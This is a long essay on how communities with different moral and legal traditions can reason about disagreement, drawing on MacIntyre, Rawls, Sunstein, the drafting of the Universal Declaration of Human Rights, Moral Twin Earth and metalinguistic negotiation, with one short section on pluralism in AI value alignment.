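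*Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) gives MacIntyre's three requirements for resolving a crisis. People must solve the problem that caused it, explain why their old view was open to that failure, and fit both the solution and the explanation into the longer story of their tradition. The elders could meet all three by allowing leases and saying that their purpose had always been to feed everyone. If their own tradition had no answer and only their neighbours' wider outlook could explain the failure, they could rationally adopt that outlook. In either case they would be acting on a standard they held before they met their neighbours. "Every family should eat" would then be a shared reason for allowing leases, which they could find without a neutral language.

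MacIntyre warns converts against overconfidence. In his 1977 essay on such crises, he contrasts Jane Austen's Emma with Hamlet. Emma learns that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position and adopts Mr Knightley's view as simply correct. Hamlet's experience shows that the next account may fail too, so the most anyone can claim is to have the best account so far.

All this looks easy in the valley example because the elders defended their rule with a claim about food. If they had said that their ancestors forbade leases, no harvest could have proved them wrong. Peña (2019), in *Alasdair Agonistes*, objects that almost all MacIntyre's examples of rational change come from the natural sciences. Astronomers know they have a problem when a planet is not where their theory predicts, but a moral community can often redescribe a failure as a test of faith or a sacrifice worth making.

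Another problem, which Cooper raises, is that people always tell the story of a crisis from within some tradition, which also supplies their idea of success. MacIntyre's 1985 lecture may therefore show that changing traditions can be rational, but not that it brings anyone closer to the truth. The elders have a partial answer, because whether the children are fed doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but many moral questions have no such check.

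MacIntyre's test is fair only if somebody also asks whether the tradition would have failed if outsiders had left it alone. Nuala's relatives lost their pasture because the English had taken control of the country, so the loss did not show anything wrong with their ideas about land. Similarly, if a mining company took half the valley and the elders' rule then failed to feed everyone, the company could offer a neat explanation of a failure it had caused.

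### Deciding before the crisis comes

Many parties to a dispute are not in a crisis of this kind. MacIntyre concedes, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that when two traditions meet, it may be impossible "for some considerable stretch of time" to show that either is superior. A judge who has to rule on the pasture by Friday can't wait for one tradition to break down. She can't get a verdict from his theory, since both sides may be justified in keeping their views.

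It does suggest that the judge, who has no time to acquire a second first language, should ask someone who already has one, such as Nuala. Besides asking for the Irish word for "owner", the judge should ask which sentences in the draft order have no good Irish version, and whether Nuala's family could accept them without conceding that the planters were right. Nuala isn't neutral, and she may depend on the planters for her wages, so the judge would do well to ask another bilingual with different loyalties the same questions.

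The judge could also ask each side how its way of holding land could fail by its own standards. If the planters say that enclosure makes land more productive and Nuala's family says that common grazing keeps the poor alive, each side can investigate the other's claim. The two sides may not give such helpful answers, and the findings wouldn't be ready by Friday, but a later court could use them.

The town's official name has been Londonderry since the early seventeenth century, but from 1984 it had a Derry City Council, as the Dublin Review of Books notes. Some people avoid choosing by writing "Derry/Londonderry", which gave the town its nickname, Stroke City. In 2013, when it was the UK City of Culture, the organisers built the main events around Columba. *Feeling Included/Excluded* describes him as a symbol of identity for both Catholics and Protestants, and recounts how a three-day pageant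 blended their traditions about him into a "shared narrative". People could enjoy the pageant together without agreeing on who had been entitled to the land in 1700.

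## Agreement on rules without agreement on reasons

Some philosophers and lawyers think that much of the law can work as the Columba pageant did. If two parties can accept the same rule, each for its own reasons, a judge with little time can decide the case without examining their histories or theology.

### Toleration, sentencing and reverence for life

Rawls gave this idea its best-known form in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that people who are free to think for themselves will keep disagreeing about religion and how to live, however well they reason, and that a state would have to use force to make them all accept one view. But they could still agree, he thought, on some principles of justice, such as religious toleration. A Christian may support toleration because she thinks forced faith is worthless, a follower of Kant because he thinks people should direct their own lives,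 and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which he called a modus vivendi. Many Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, and they tolerated each other only where neither side could win. Rawls expected such a truce to last only as long as the balance of power did. People in an overlapping consensus would keep tolerating the other side even if their own grew strong enough to stop, because they think toleration is right. While the two sides are evenly matched, though, an observer may find it hard to tell a consensus from a truce.

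Judges can seldom wait for agreement on principles as large as these. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1994) argues that they often settle a case through an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which they agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation but leave the deeper theory open. Legislators do this too. Three of them can vote to protect an endangered beetle for different reasons, one because she thinks people have duties to nature, another because he fears for the ecosystem, and the third because she hopes it will yield a medicine.

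Sunstein's best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal judges. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence of how small changes in a sentence affect crime. The commission gave up on theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had already been giving. Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, explained that there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions". An average preserves past judges' mistakes, and Sunstein admits that the commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. He also admits that people can agree perfectly about what a rule means even when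 the rule is bad.

Rawls was mostly interested in people who agree on something abstract but disagree about particular cases. Sunstein is mostly interested in the reverse, where people agree on a case but not on anything more abstract. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) associates abstract agreement with the writing of constitutions, where "freedom of speech" may be all that everyone can accept, and agreement on particular practices with life under an existing constitution. His judges share some reasons, since they agree on the narrow explanation as well as the result, but they don't share a reason for the explanation.

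Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, extends Rawls's idea to whole civilisations. He hopes that they could agree on norms of conduct without coercion, justify those norms from their own beliefs, and accept that their reasons differ. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) gives his example of the Buddhist reverence for life, which supports human life and dignity much as Western humanism does but rests on a very different philosophy.

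Taylor also separates a norm from its legal form. "It is wrong to kill me" and "I have a right to life" are not quite equivalent, because a right resembles property in that its holder has a part in enforcing it and can in principle waive it. A people might accept the norm against killing but dislike the form. Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, for example, thought that Western legal culture broke communities apart. So "human rights" may be the wrong name for what everyone could agree on. The political scientist Jack Donnelly proposed "human dignity", but the Japanese lawyer Yasuaki Onuma objected that "dignity" comes from the same Western philosophy. He preferred "spiritual and material well-being", which Taylor thinks may be too vague. Taylor isn't worried by the lack of a good name, because the parties only need to agree on a list of norms, not on what to call the value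 behind them.

When Taylor presented his paper at a workshop in Bangkok, Donald Emmerson pointed out that the proposal assumes a liberal democracy. People in an authoritarian state have little room to reach an unforced consensus, and their government can sign a treaty without consulting them. Some norms also lack support in some cultures. Taylor advised reformers not to present gender equality as a radical break with the past, because doing so could provoke a backlash. That may be wise, but it implies that the overlap does not yet exist.

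### Writing the Universal Declaration

The best-known attempt at such an agreement is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* quotes a story about it from *Man and the State* (1951), by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. When someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights, the champions replied that they agreed "provided we are not asked why".

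The drafting records are more complicated than the story, because they show that the delegates did keep asking why. Much of their argument was about which wording would let them stop asking.

In June 1947 a small working group proposed an opening article that called all men brothers and described them as "endowed with reason". Pallares-Yabur (2022) argues in *Charles Malik, His Idea of 'Reason'* that the phrase probably came from Charles Malik of Lebanon, a philosopher who drew on Thomas Aquinas, although no record names the proposer. The next day the Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, asked to add to reason an idea whose literal translation from Chinese was "two-man-mindedness". He offered "sympathy" or "consciousness of his fellow men" as English equivalents (UN Commission on Human Rights, *Summary record of the 8th meeting*, 1947). The summary omits the Chinese word, but scholars identify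 it as *ren*, a central virtue in Confucian ethics.

Three days later Chang told his colleagues that he was "fumbling for some word" and would accept "conscience" until he found a better one, but he never got a better one into the text. Mary Ann Glendon, a historian of the Declaration whom Pallares-Yabur quotes, thinks "conscience" obscured what Chang meant. An English reader is likely to think of an inner sense of having done wrong, whereas *ren* concerns how people respond to one another. The difference mattered to Chang's case for rights. The University of Oxford's *Chinese have no concept of human rights* explains that he opposed the Christian language of endowed rights and wanted to base rights on people's capacity to sympathise with others.

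A later draft stated that people are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. The United Nations' *Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1948) records the Belgian delegate warning that these words could lead to long philosophical arguments. Brazil had already proposed saying that human beings were "created in the image and likeness of God". Columbia University's *Article 1* reports that the delegates voted 29 to 4, with 9 abstentions, to delete "by nature", and that Chang supported this as the best way to avoid theological debate. He then proposed deleting reason and conscience as well, but Malik objected that the article should state what distinguishes people from animals. A few weeks after the General Assembly adopted the Declaration, Malik told a Canadian audience that "endowed" meant "endowed by nature" anyway. He saw "ample room" to read natural law into the text.

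Chang and Malik had accepted the same sentence, and each could find his own philosophy in it. Rawls and Taylor could count this as a success. But the agreement on "conscience" looks more like accepting a word while giving it different meanings than accepting a norm for different reasons. The ambiguity probably did little harm, because hardly anyone's house or liberty depends on what "conscience" means in Article 1.

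"Property" is a riskier word, and the delegates argued about it. Malik thought nobody could live without something of his own. Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile wanted the article to recognise the community's rights over all property. Geoffrey Wilson of the United Kingdom suggested a right to as much property as a person needs for the average standard of life in his country, and Ralph Harry of Australia thought it might be better to leave property out. The final text gives everyone the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others", and forbids taking it arbitrarily. An Oluwa elder and an English landlord could both accept that wording, but it doesn't settle the question they would dispute in court, whether a chief may sell family land.

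In 1947 UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 copies of a survey on the philosophical basis of human rights and received about sixty replies. Defenders of human rights have since cited the survey as proof that the agreement went much deeper than the wording, because every culture already held the underlying principles. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale, who collected the replies and refusals from the archives, finds this implausible. The British poet Herbert Read, for instance, answered that the very words could not "be interchanged internationally without ambiguity and misunderstanding". The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) recounts that most members of the Commission on Human Rights apparently did not know the survey was under way. The Commission voted 8 to 4 not to distribute UNESCO's report on it. The diplomats therefore reached agreement without the philosophers'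 findings, which if anything supports Maritain.

The American Anthropological Association objected to the project itself in its 1947 "Statement on Human Rights". Goodale traced the statement to a draft that the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote for the UNESCO survey. The Association argued that people acquire their values from their own culture and that nobody had found a scientific way to rank cultures. It asked how a declaration based on the values of Western Europe and America could apply to everyone. But the Association also wanted everyone to respect other cultures, which weakens its argument because that is a universal norm that many cultures reject. Taylor's distinction answers part of the objection, because a norm can start in Europe and still have support in Buddhism. But Herskovits was right to worry about whose values the drafters had in mind, because Nigeria, for example,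 was still a British colony in 1948, and the people of Lagos had no delegate of their own.

### Which reasons may support a law

Brazil's amendment raises the wider question of whether a law may rest on a reason that only believers accept. In "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that citizens may use religious language in newspapers, meetings and campaigns. But he thinks someone must translate their reasons into language that people of any faith or none can follow before those reasons can support a statute, a judgment or an official decision.

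Habermas thinks secular citizens should help believers with this translation, and should be open to finding some truth in what religious people say. His example of a good translation is very close to Brazil's amendment. The belief that God made human beings in his image becomes the idea that all human beings have equal dignity, which everyone must respect.

A believer may feel that this translation keeps the conclusion but drops the reason. Ruth's conviction that you don't sell your dead might similarly enter the law as "respect for human remains", which would protect the bones but might let a company move them, as long as it did so carefully. Habermas can answer that Ruth may still say what she likes in public, because his requirement applies only to what officials write into law. That is true, but the law will decide what happens to her field.

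Other philosophers doubt that a common language is necessary. On the "consensus" view of public justification, a law is legitimate only if there are reasons for it that all reasonable citizens can share. Rawls leaned toward this view. He let citizens support toleration for reasons drawn from their own outlooks, but on basic questions he expected them to be able to defend laws by appeal to shared political values, such as equal liberty. On the "convergence" view, which Gaus defended with the American philosopher Kevin Vallier, a law is legitimate if each citizen has a good enough reason of her own to accept it, even if no two citizens have the same reason.

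Suppose a town is thinking of closing its shops on Sundays. A Christian baker wants to go to church, a shop assistant wants a day with her children, and a cyclist wants quiet roads. A convergence theorist can count all three reasons toward justifying the closure. A consensus theorist would set aside the baker's and look for a reason everyone could share, such as workers' need for rest.

A Jewish grocer who already closes on Saturdays would lose a second day's trade under the law. On the convergence view, her faith can count against the law just as the baker's counts for it, so the town may have to exempt her or drop the plan. Because this view admits more reasons against laws as well as for them, it could leave a very diverse town with few laws. On the consensus view, the grocer's religious duty is not itself a reason against closing, so she would have to object in shared terms. She could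 make a good case, for example, that the town was treating her religion worse than the baker's.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong has raised a worry about sincerity. If the shop assistant is an atheist and tells the baker that God commands a day of rest, she is offering him a reason that she thinks is false. But she doesn't have to offer him a reason, because he already has his own, and she only needs to know that he has one. The difficulty comes later, when a judge must decide whether the law covers a petrol station and can rely only on the different reasons people had for supporting it, which were church services, family outings and quiet roads.

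### When the rule meets a new case

Suppose Ruth's county adopts the rule "No company may dig up a burial ground". Ruth supports it because she thinks nobody may sell the dead. Daniel, a lawyer, supports it because he thinks a family should control its own graves. Helen, a water engineer, supports it because digging there could pollute the wells. They are all pleased with the rule, and nobody asks why anyone else voted for it. Three cases then come up, and each of them says what the county should do:

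| Case | Ruth | Daniel | Helen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company starts digging without asking the family | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| The Harts want to sell their burial ground to a company, which will dig it up, to pay for their daughter's operation | Forbid | Allow | Forbid |
| The Lowes want to hire a company to move their graves before the river washes them away | Allow | Allow | Forbid |

Ruth and Daniel disagree about the Harts along the line that Taylor drew. Daniel thinks the protection is the family's right, which the family can waive, while Ruth thinks it is a duty to the dead, which no living person can waive. The wording of the rule supports Ruth, but Daniel will say that the county has turned a protection for families against a family. The supporters divide differently over the Lowes, because Ruth doesn't object to moving graves that nobody is selling, while Helen cares only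 about the wells.

Sunstein (1995) replies in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree about something abstract, they can move to something more particular. This works well for the Lowes, since Helen may withdraw her objection if the company digs in the dry season and seals the coffins. The county could also reason by analogy, as Sunstein thinks judges usually do. Perhaps it once let a church move its graveyard back from a crumbling cliff. The modest principle that people may move graves to save them would explain that decision and cover the Lowes too, without anyone having to say what the living owe the dead.

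It works less well for the Harts, because the county must either let them sell or stop them. Sunstein argues that a narrow ruling at least makes defeat easier to bear. If the county allows the sale only because a child needs an operation, Ruth will lose "a decision, but not the world", and she may win the next case. This may not comfort her much when a company offers her the price the Harts got.

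Defenders of the agreement can add that shared reasons would not have prevented the quarrel. Three people who supported the rule out of respect for the dead could still disagree about whether selling a grave to save a child is disrespectful. Lillehammer makes this point about new cases. Meanwhile, the rule has stopped every company that came without asking, which was the problem the county had to solve.

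These are good arguments for adopting the rule, but not for Maritain's condition that nobody should ask why. If the council had asked each supporter about a few imaginary cases before the vote, it would have discovered the disagreement about consent and could have dealt with it in the text. Ruth, Daniel and Helen would have needed to know one another's reasons, but not to agree with them.

### Whose values an AI system should follow

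Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies Rawls's idea to artificial intelligence. He argues that even developers who had discovered the true morality could not persuade everyone of it, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people. He looks instead for fair principles that people can endorse for different reasons. One candidate is human rights, which writers have defended from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But rights against harm give designers little guidance about what a system should aim at, and rights to goods such as health care have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and transparency. He asks whether such words are "placeholders", because one person may apply "fairness" only to a system's procedures and another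 also to who benefits from it. He thinks it might be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-wrote, addresses the problem of new cases. Developers often represent people's values as a ranking of options. A ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but it leaves out their reasons, so a system has little to guide it in an unfamiliar situation. The paper proposes "thick models of value", a name that alludes to thick concepts, which would record how people justify their values and how those values support one another. It describes the approach as still mostly theoretical. With Ruth's and Daniel's reasons on record, such a model might predict that they would disagree about the Harts, but somebody would still have to decide whether the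 Harts could sell.

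## Whether the two sides disagree or talk past each other

Ruth says it would be wrong for the Harts to sell their burial ground, and Daniel says it wouldn't. Ruth may call an act wrong when it breaks a duty to the living or the dead, while Daniel may call an act wrong only when it violates somebody's rights. If that is what they mean, both may be telling the truth even though they appear to disagree. Similarly, when burgers are served with French fries, an Englishman can truthfully say they come with chips and an American can truthfully say they don't.

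The same doubt arises whenever two groups apply "right" or "wrong" by different criteria. If they mean different things by these words, they are not contradicting each other, and a reason for one side's conclusion may have no bearing on the other's. If they mean the same thing, that shared meaning needs an explanation, since the groups apply the words to different acts.

In 1952 the British philosopher R. M. Hare told a story about a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) retell it in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, though they reject its stereotype of native peoples. The missionary and the islanders both use "good" to commend people, but he applies it to the meek and gentle, and they apply it to bold, burly people who collect more scalps than average. Hare thought it obvious that they disagree about who is good. He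 concluded that "good" must mean the same to both, and that its meaning lies in commending, since that is what their uses have in common.

On Hare's view, any two peoples who commend things can disagree morally, but they have little basis for reasoning about their disagreement. They could commend opposite things forever without either side misusing the word "good".

### Moral Twin Earth

Other philosophers looked for the common meaning in the world instead of in the speakers' attitudes. Their model was the word "water". In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which people there call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. Putnam argued that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, even though both peoples would describe the liquid in the same way, because the reference depends on which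 substance the speakers have been in contact with.

Another American philosopher, Richard Boyd, proposed in 1988 that "good" works in a similar way. It refers to the property that regulates people's use of the word, roughly the one that causes them to apply it as they do. This would explain how two people with very different theories of goodness could still be talking about the same thing, as an alchemist and a modern chemist can both talk about water.

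Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s with a thought experiment they called Moral Twin Earth. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, sets it out in steps:

1. People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as we do. They rely on these words when deciding what to do, usually act on their answers, and treat them as especially important.
2. Different properties regulate the two planets' use of the words. In the story, people on Earth call an act good if it produces the most happiness overall. People on Moral Twin Earth call it good if they could will everyone to act on the same principle, a test that comes from Kant.
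3. An Earthling says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many lives. A Twin Earthling says it would not be good.
4. If "good" works like "water", they are talking about different properties. Both may be right, and they don't disagree.
5. But they clearly do seem to disagree, so "good" does not work like "water".

Horgan and Timmons offer this as an objection to the idea that moral words get their meaning from a causal link to some natural property, not as proof that there are no moral facts. If they are right, the two planets have in common the role that "good" plays in people's lives, which is close to what Hare thought.

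The argument depends on the intuition in the last step. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, doubts that people have firm intuitions about communities so remote from each other. Did ancient Egyptians and Aztecs really disagree about whether it is "permissible" to remove the heart from a human sacrifice? Dogramaci finds no obvious answer. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the story leaves out too much and loses its force once somebody fills in the details. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the intuition against Jorn Sonderholm, who considers it unreliable.

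Boyd added a condition that critics often overlook. For "good" to refer to goodness, the people who use the word must tend to get closer to the truth about goodness over time. Väyrynen asks what would happen if people on the two planets kept reasoning, free of bias and self-interest. If their views converged, Boyd could say that they had been talking about the same thing all along, as he would say of people who once disagreed about slavery. If their views never converged, Väyrynen thinks it would no longer be clear that they had been talking about the same thing, so Boyd's theory survives in either case.

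This is a good reply for Boyd, but it doesn't help people at a land hearing, who can't wait to see whether their descendants' views converge. They can only look for small signs of convergence, such as whether either side changes its verdict when it learns new facts.

Dogramaci would welcome the conclusion that the two planets do not disagree. If five communities all contradict one another and none has better evidence than the rest, each has at most a one in five chance of being right, a situation Dogramaci calls a moral lottery. There is no lottery if the communities have different moral concepts, because then they do not contradict one another. One kind of charity suggests that their concepts do differ. An interpreter who wants a people's moral beliefs to come out true can often give their moral words whatever meaning makes those beliefs true, given how they use the words.

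Davidson expected charity to reveal agreement, but here it removes the disagreement by interpreting the two communities as talking about different things. Each community can stay confident in its views, but only because nothing others say about "right" counts against those views. Dogramaci adds that the communities might still disagree in other ways, for example about what to do or how to use their words.

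### Arguing about what a word should mean

Plunkett and Sundell think that many moral and legal disputes are disagreements about how to use words. They argue that Hare, and later Horgan and Timmons, inferred too quickly that two sides who disagree mean the same thing by their words.

*Antipositivist Arguments from Legal Thought and Talk* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2014) illustrates the idea with a philosophy department that gives tenure to anyone who has written a book. Don, a newcomer, already knows that Adam has published a monograph and Charlie a collection of articles. When Peggy tells him that Adam has written a book and Charlie hasn't, he learns how the department uses "book", but nothing new about Adam or Charlie.

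Suppose Don and Peggy are rewriting their department's tenure rules, and nobody has settled what "book" will cover. Don says that Charlie wrote a book, and Peggy says that he didn't. They both know exactly what Charlie published, but each is using "book" in the way they think the department should use it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning that people argue about how to use a word by using it in competing ways. The argument is worth having because people's jobs depend on the outcome.

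Their moral example is waterboarding, an interrogation method that makes prisoners feel they are drowning. Ben, a government lawyer, says it isn't torture, because he follows an old US Justice Department definition that required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a bodily function. His critic says it is torture, because she follows the United Nations definition, which includes any severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. Each statement is true by the speaker's own definition, but they still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

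In a legal example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a gardener drives in on a riding mower. Everyone knows what a riding mower is like, but "vehicle" is too vague to settle whether it counts. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that a judge who rules on the mower may be deciding what the word should cover, even if she believes she is reporting what it already covers. They think this mistake is easy to make because the two activities are so similar. Judges also have a motive not to correct it, since the public expects them to apply the law and tends to dismiss arguments about words as "just semantics".

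The dispute at Gove may have been partly of this kind. One can read the Yolngu clans' use of "proprietary" as a mistake about English usage, or as a proposal that an Australian court should use the word for land like theirs. Blackburn appealed to the word's usual implications, which is a good way to correct a mistake about usage but doesn't help much in assessing a proposal about how the word should be used.

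If it was a proposal, the two sides could have looked for shared reasons without first agreeing on a definition. They could have asked, for example, what would happen to people who depend on land they can't sell if the law did not count that land as property. But they would have needed some common idea of what the word "property" was for.

### The case for a shared meaning

Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, doubt that people can count on sharing an idea of what a word is for. Ben and his critic can disagree about which definition of "torture" serves its purpose better only if they have the same purpose in mind. She may think the word is meant to protect human dignity, while he thinks it must also leave room for collective security. If using different criteria is enough for them to mean different things by "torture", then having different views of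 its purpose should be enough for them to talk past each other about which definition is better. Plunkett and Sundell could reply that a rough overlap in their views of the purpose is enough. But then a rough overlap in how Ben and his critic apply "torture" might also be enough for a shared meaning.

Schroeter and colleagues also look at how people behave in such debates. If Ben's own criteria determined what he meant by "torture", he could define it as giving sweets to prisoners, and whatever followed from that definition would be true when he said it. Ben would find this absurd, because he thinks he can be wrong about torture. If he learned what waterboarding feels like and how it affects people years later, he might decide that it is torture after all. He would say that he had learned something about torture, not that he had changed the subject. When he defends his definition in court,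 he has to cite statutes and precedents that his critic can also use.

Schroeter and colleagues conclude that charity favours a shared meaning. An interpreter who looks only at which acts Ben now calls torture will give his word a private meaning that makes him right, but one who also considers which corrections Ben would accept will conclude that he means what his critic means and may be mistaken. They think the second reading is more charitable because it respects Ben's own view of what he is doing, though they present it as a default that strong evidence could overturn. They also allow that the meaning of a word like "athlete" can shift with the conversation, so that people at a racecourse may count a champion horse as one. Such shifts matter little, whereas law and morality need words whose meanings stay fixed from one case to the next.

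Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, takes a position in between. He agrees that some disputes about values are about words, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they say people choose the best use of a word based on its existing social role. He suggests that speakers share a "core meaning", a lowest common denominator that lets them coordinate their actions. For instance, Ben and his critic would presumably both count the rack as torture, whatever they think of waterboarding.

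Schroeter and colleagues suspect that people who knowingly go on fighting over a word are often avoiding the real issue. Their example is American senators who argued about whether care for the elderly counted as "infrastructure". The Democrats wanted the care to seem as urgent as roads and bridges, and the Republicans did not want to oppose a popular measure openly. An honest debate would have been about whether to pay for the care.

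That diagnosis fits the senators, but it would be unfair to the Yolngu clans. A court would protect property and might not protect anything else, so the clans could hardly drop the word "property" and argue about the mine directly. As Plunkett and Sundell point out, people have good reason to argue over a word when something important depends on who or what it covers.

The argument for a shared meaning is persuasive for Ben and his critic, who answer to the same courts, but weaker for two peoples who have never corrected each other's use of a word. A Yolngu elder knew from her own law which clan belonged to which land, and had no reason to think that an English precedent could prove her wrong. "Wrong" is more likely than "property" to have a shared meaning, because people who call a lie wrong do not mean that it is wrong only in their own jurisdiction. But surveys may show that speakers of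 different languages use different criteria when they apply their words for "immoral".

If two sides mean the same thing by a moral word, evidence that one of them is mistaken matters to both, so the search for shared reasons has its best chance of succeeding. They can look for signs of a shared meaning by asking each other what would change their minds. If Daniel says that nothing Ruth could tell him about the dead would count as a correction, he may mean something different by "wrong" than she does.

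### When people disagree about "ought"

People who disagree about how to define "torture" can ask which definition they ought to use. This is harder when the disputed word is "ought", because the question already uses it. Plunkett and Sundell concede that this is a problem for their analysis.

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) is about this problem. He imagines a community with a word, which we can call "ought-2", that guides its decisions just as "ought" guides ours but applies to different acts. There might be a promise that people ought to keep but ought-2 to break, without anyone being mistaken about either word. It may also be that people ought to live by our word but ought-2 to live by theirs. There seems to be a further question about which word is really the better guide, but any words we use to ask it may already favour one side.

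If there is no fact about which word to use, the two communities could exchange every reason they have without either being mistaken at any point. Eklund considers avoiding this result by holding that any two words that guide decisions in the same way must refer to the same thing. The communities would then really disagree about the promise, and at least one of them would be wrong. But this proposal needs an explanation of why a word's role should determine what it refers to, since the role of "water" doesn't determine what "water" refers to.

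People also have to choose which of their existing normative concepts to use. McPherson and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Ethics and the Methodology of Normative Inquiry*, contrast concepts whose importance is clear with concepts that are easy to apply. What someone ought to do, all things considered, is clearly important, but people disagree about what that is. They can more easily recognise a betrayal, but may not know how much weight to give it. A mediator faces a similar choice. If she asks what ought to happen to a burial ground, both sides will care about the answer but may not know how to settle it. If she asks whether a sale would betray the dead, Ruth will answer at once, but the company's agent may not think the answer matters.

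Even Eklund's communities, an extreme case, would have something to settle if they wanted the same land. Merli suggests treating the last "ought" before someone acts as expressing an attitude, and the rest of moral language as describing facts. Two sides would then be in conflict over whether a company ought to mine a hill or leave it alone, since it can't do both, even if their other moral words had different meanings.

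### Choosing concepts by the needs they serve

In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) asks for "reasons for reasons". People who think in terms of chastity treat certain facts as reasons for praise or blame. Before arguing about whether somebody was chaste, they can ask why anyone should think in those terms at all. Queloz proposes to answer such questions by looking at the needs a concept serves.

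This approach might give two peoples more to talk about when they discuss land. The English concept of property serves people who want to borrow against a farm, or sell it and move away, while a concept of land that nobody may sell serves people who need to know that their grandchildren will have somewhere to live. Each side can recognise both needs without adopting the other's concept, and a court might keep both concepts and use them for different land. The two sides would then share a reason for having each concept, even if they still disagreed about which facts count as reasons for a sale.

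Ruth might object that meeting a need isn't her reason for refusing to sell her dead. Queloz separates the reasons for using a concept from the reasons people act on when they use it. A woman visits a friend in hospital because he is her friend, even if an outsider could explain why people need to think about friendship that way. But a chairman who wrote down that Ruth's family needs somewhere to grieve would repeat the mediator's mistake, since a churchyard could meet that need just as well.

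The people who live under a decision may also need different things from a concept. Queloz takes up a debate about liberty between the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams. Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that a just law would not take any of it away. Williams thought that people on the losing side of a political decision may need to be able to say that it took away some of their liberty, even if the decision was justified. Queloz considers the needs of both the winners and the losers.

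Ruth will be in the same position if the county lets the Harts sell. In Daniel's terms, nobody has lost anything, because the family has used its own right. Ruth will need a way to say what the county gave up, and her neighbours should want her to have one if they expect her to keep accepting the county's decisions.

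## What is lost when moral words are translated

Mei's argument against Sen starts from the premise that people can attach different connotations to the same word without noticing. If this happens between neighbours who share a first language, it should happen more often between languages, where someone first has to decide which two words to treat as equivalent. Researchers have tested parts of this premise by asking people how they use moral words and, more recently, by running moral texts through translation software.

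### Where the criticism in "rude" comes from

Suppose Ruth's nephew leaves her house without saying goodbye, and she calls him rude. A guest who speaks no English asks what she said, and a neighbour answers in the guest's language that the nephew left without saying goodbye. The guest now knows what happened but not what Ruth thought of it. Philosophers would disagree about whether the neighbour translated "rude" badly.

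Some hold that criticism is part of the meaning of "rude", as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". If so, the neighbour left out part of the word's meaning. Others think that "rude" only describes, and that speakers imply the criticism by using it. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, count Väyrynen among those who hold this second view. As they describe it, listeners infer the criticism in almost any context, much as they infer from "I ate some cookies" that the speaker left a few. On this view, the neighbour translated the word correctly and could pass on Ruth's opinion in a separate remark.

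The word "lewd" gives some support to the idea that the criticism is only implied. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it was rude, so the criticism follows from a plain description. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same reasoning would force anyone who accepts that a dance was an overt sexual display to call it lewd, and so to condemn it. Many people would accept the description but refuse to condemn the dance, because they reject the sexual morality that usually goes with the word. Foot could answer that "lewd" applies to the dance even if they object to the word, just as dried plums are prunes even if somebody refuses to call them that.

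The philosopher John McDowell doubted that anyone could separate a moral word's description from its evaluation. He imagined an outsider trying to learn a close-knit community's word for some virtue without understanding what its members admired about it. If the word were a description with approval added, the outsider could learn the description and apply the word to exactly the acts that members would. McDowell thought this was impossible, because someone who does not understand the admiration cannot see what the acts have in common and will misapply the word in new cases. Bernard Williams made a similar argument.

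If McDowell is right, a translator can't start from a list of acts and add approval afterwards. She has to understand the outlook that makes those acts seem alike, which is close to what Ricoeur and MacIntyre recommend. But she doesn't have to share that outlook, since even an atheist who has heard enough sermons can usually tell what the preacher will call blasphemous.

A word can also keep its connotation while what it describes changes. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson called this persuasive definition in a 1938 article. In his example, people use "cultured" for someone who is well read and knows the arts, and they come to admire such people. If somebody then announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, the word still expresses admiration, but for different people.

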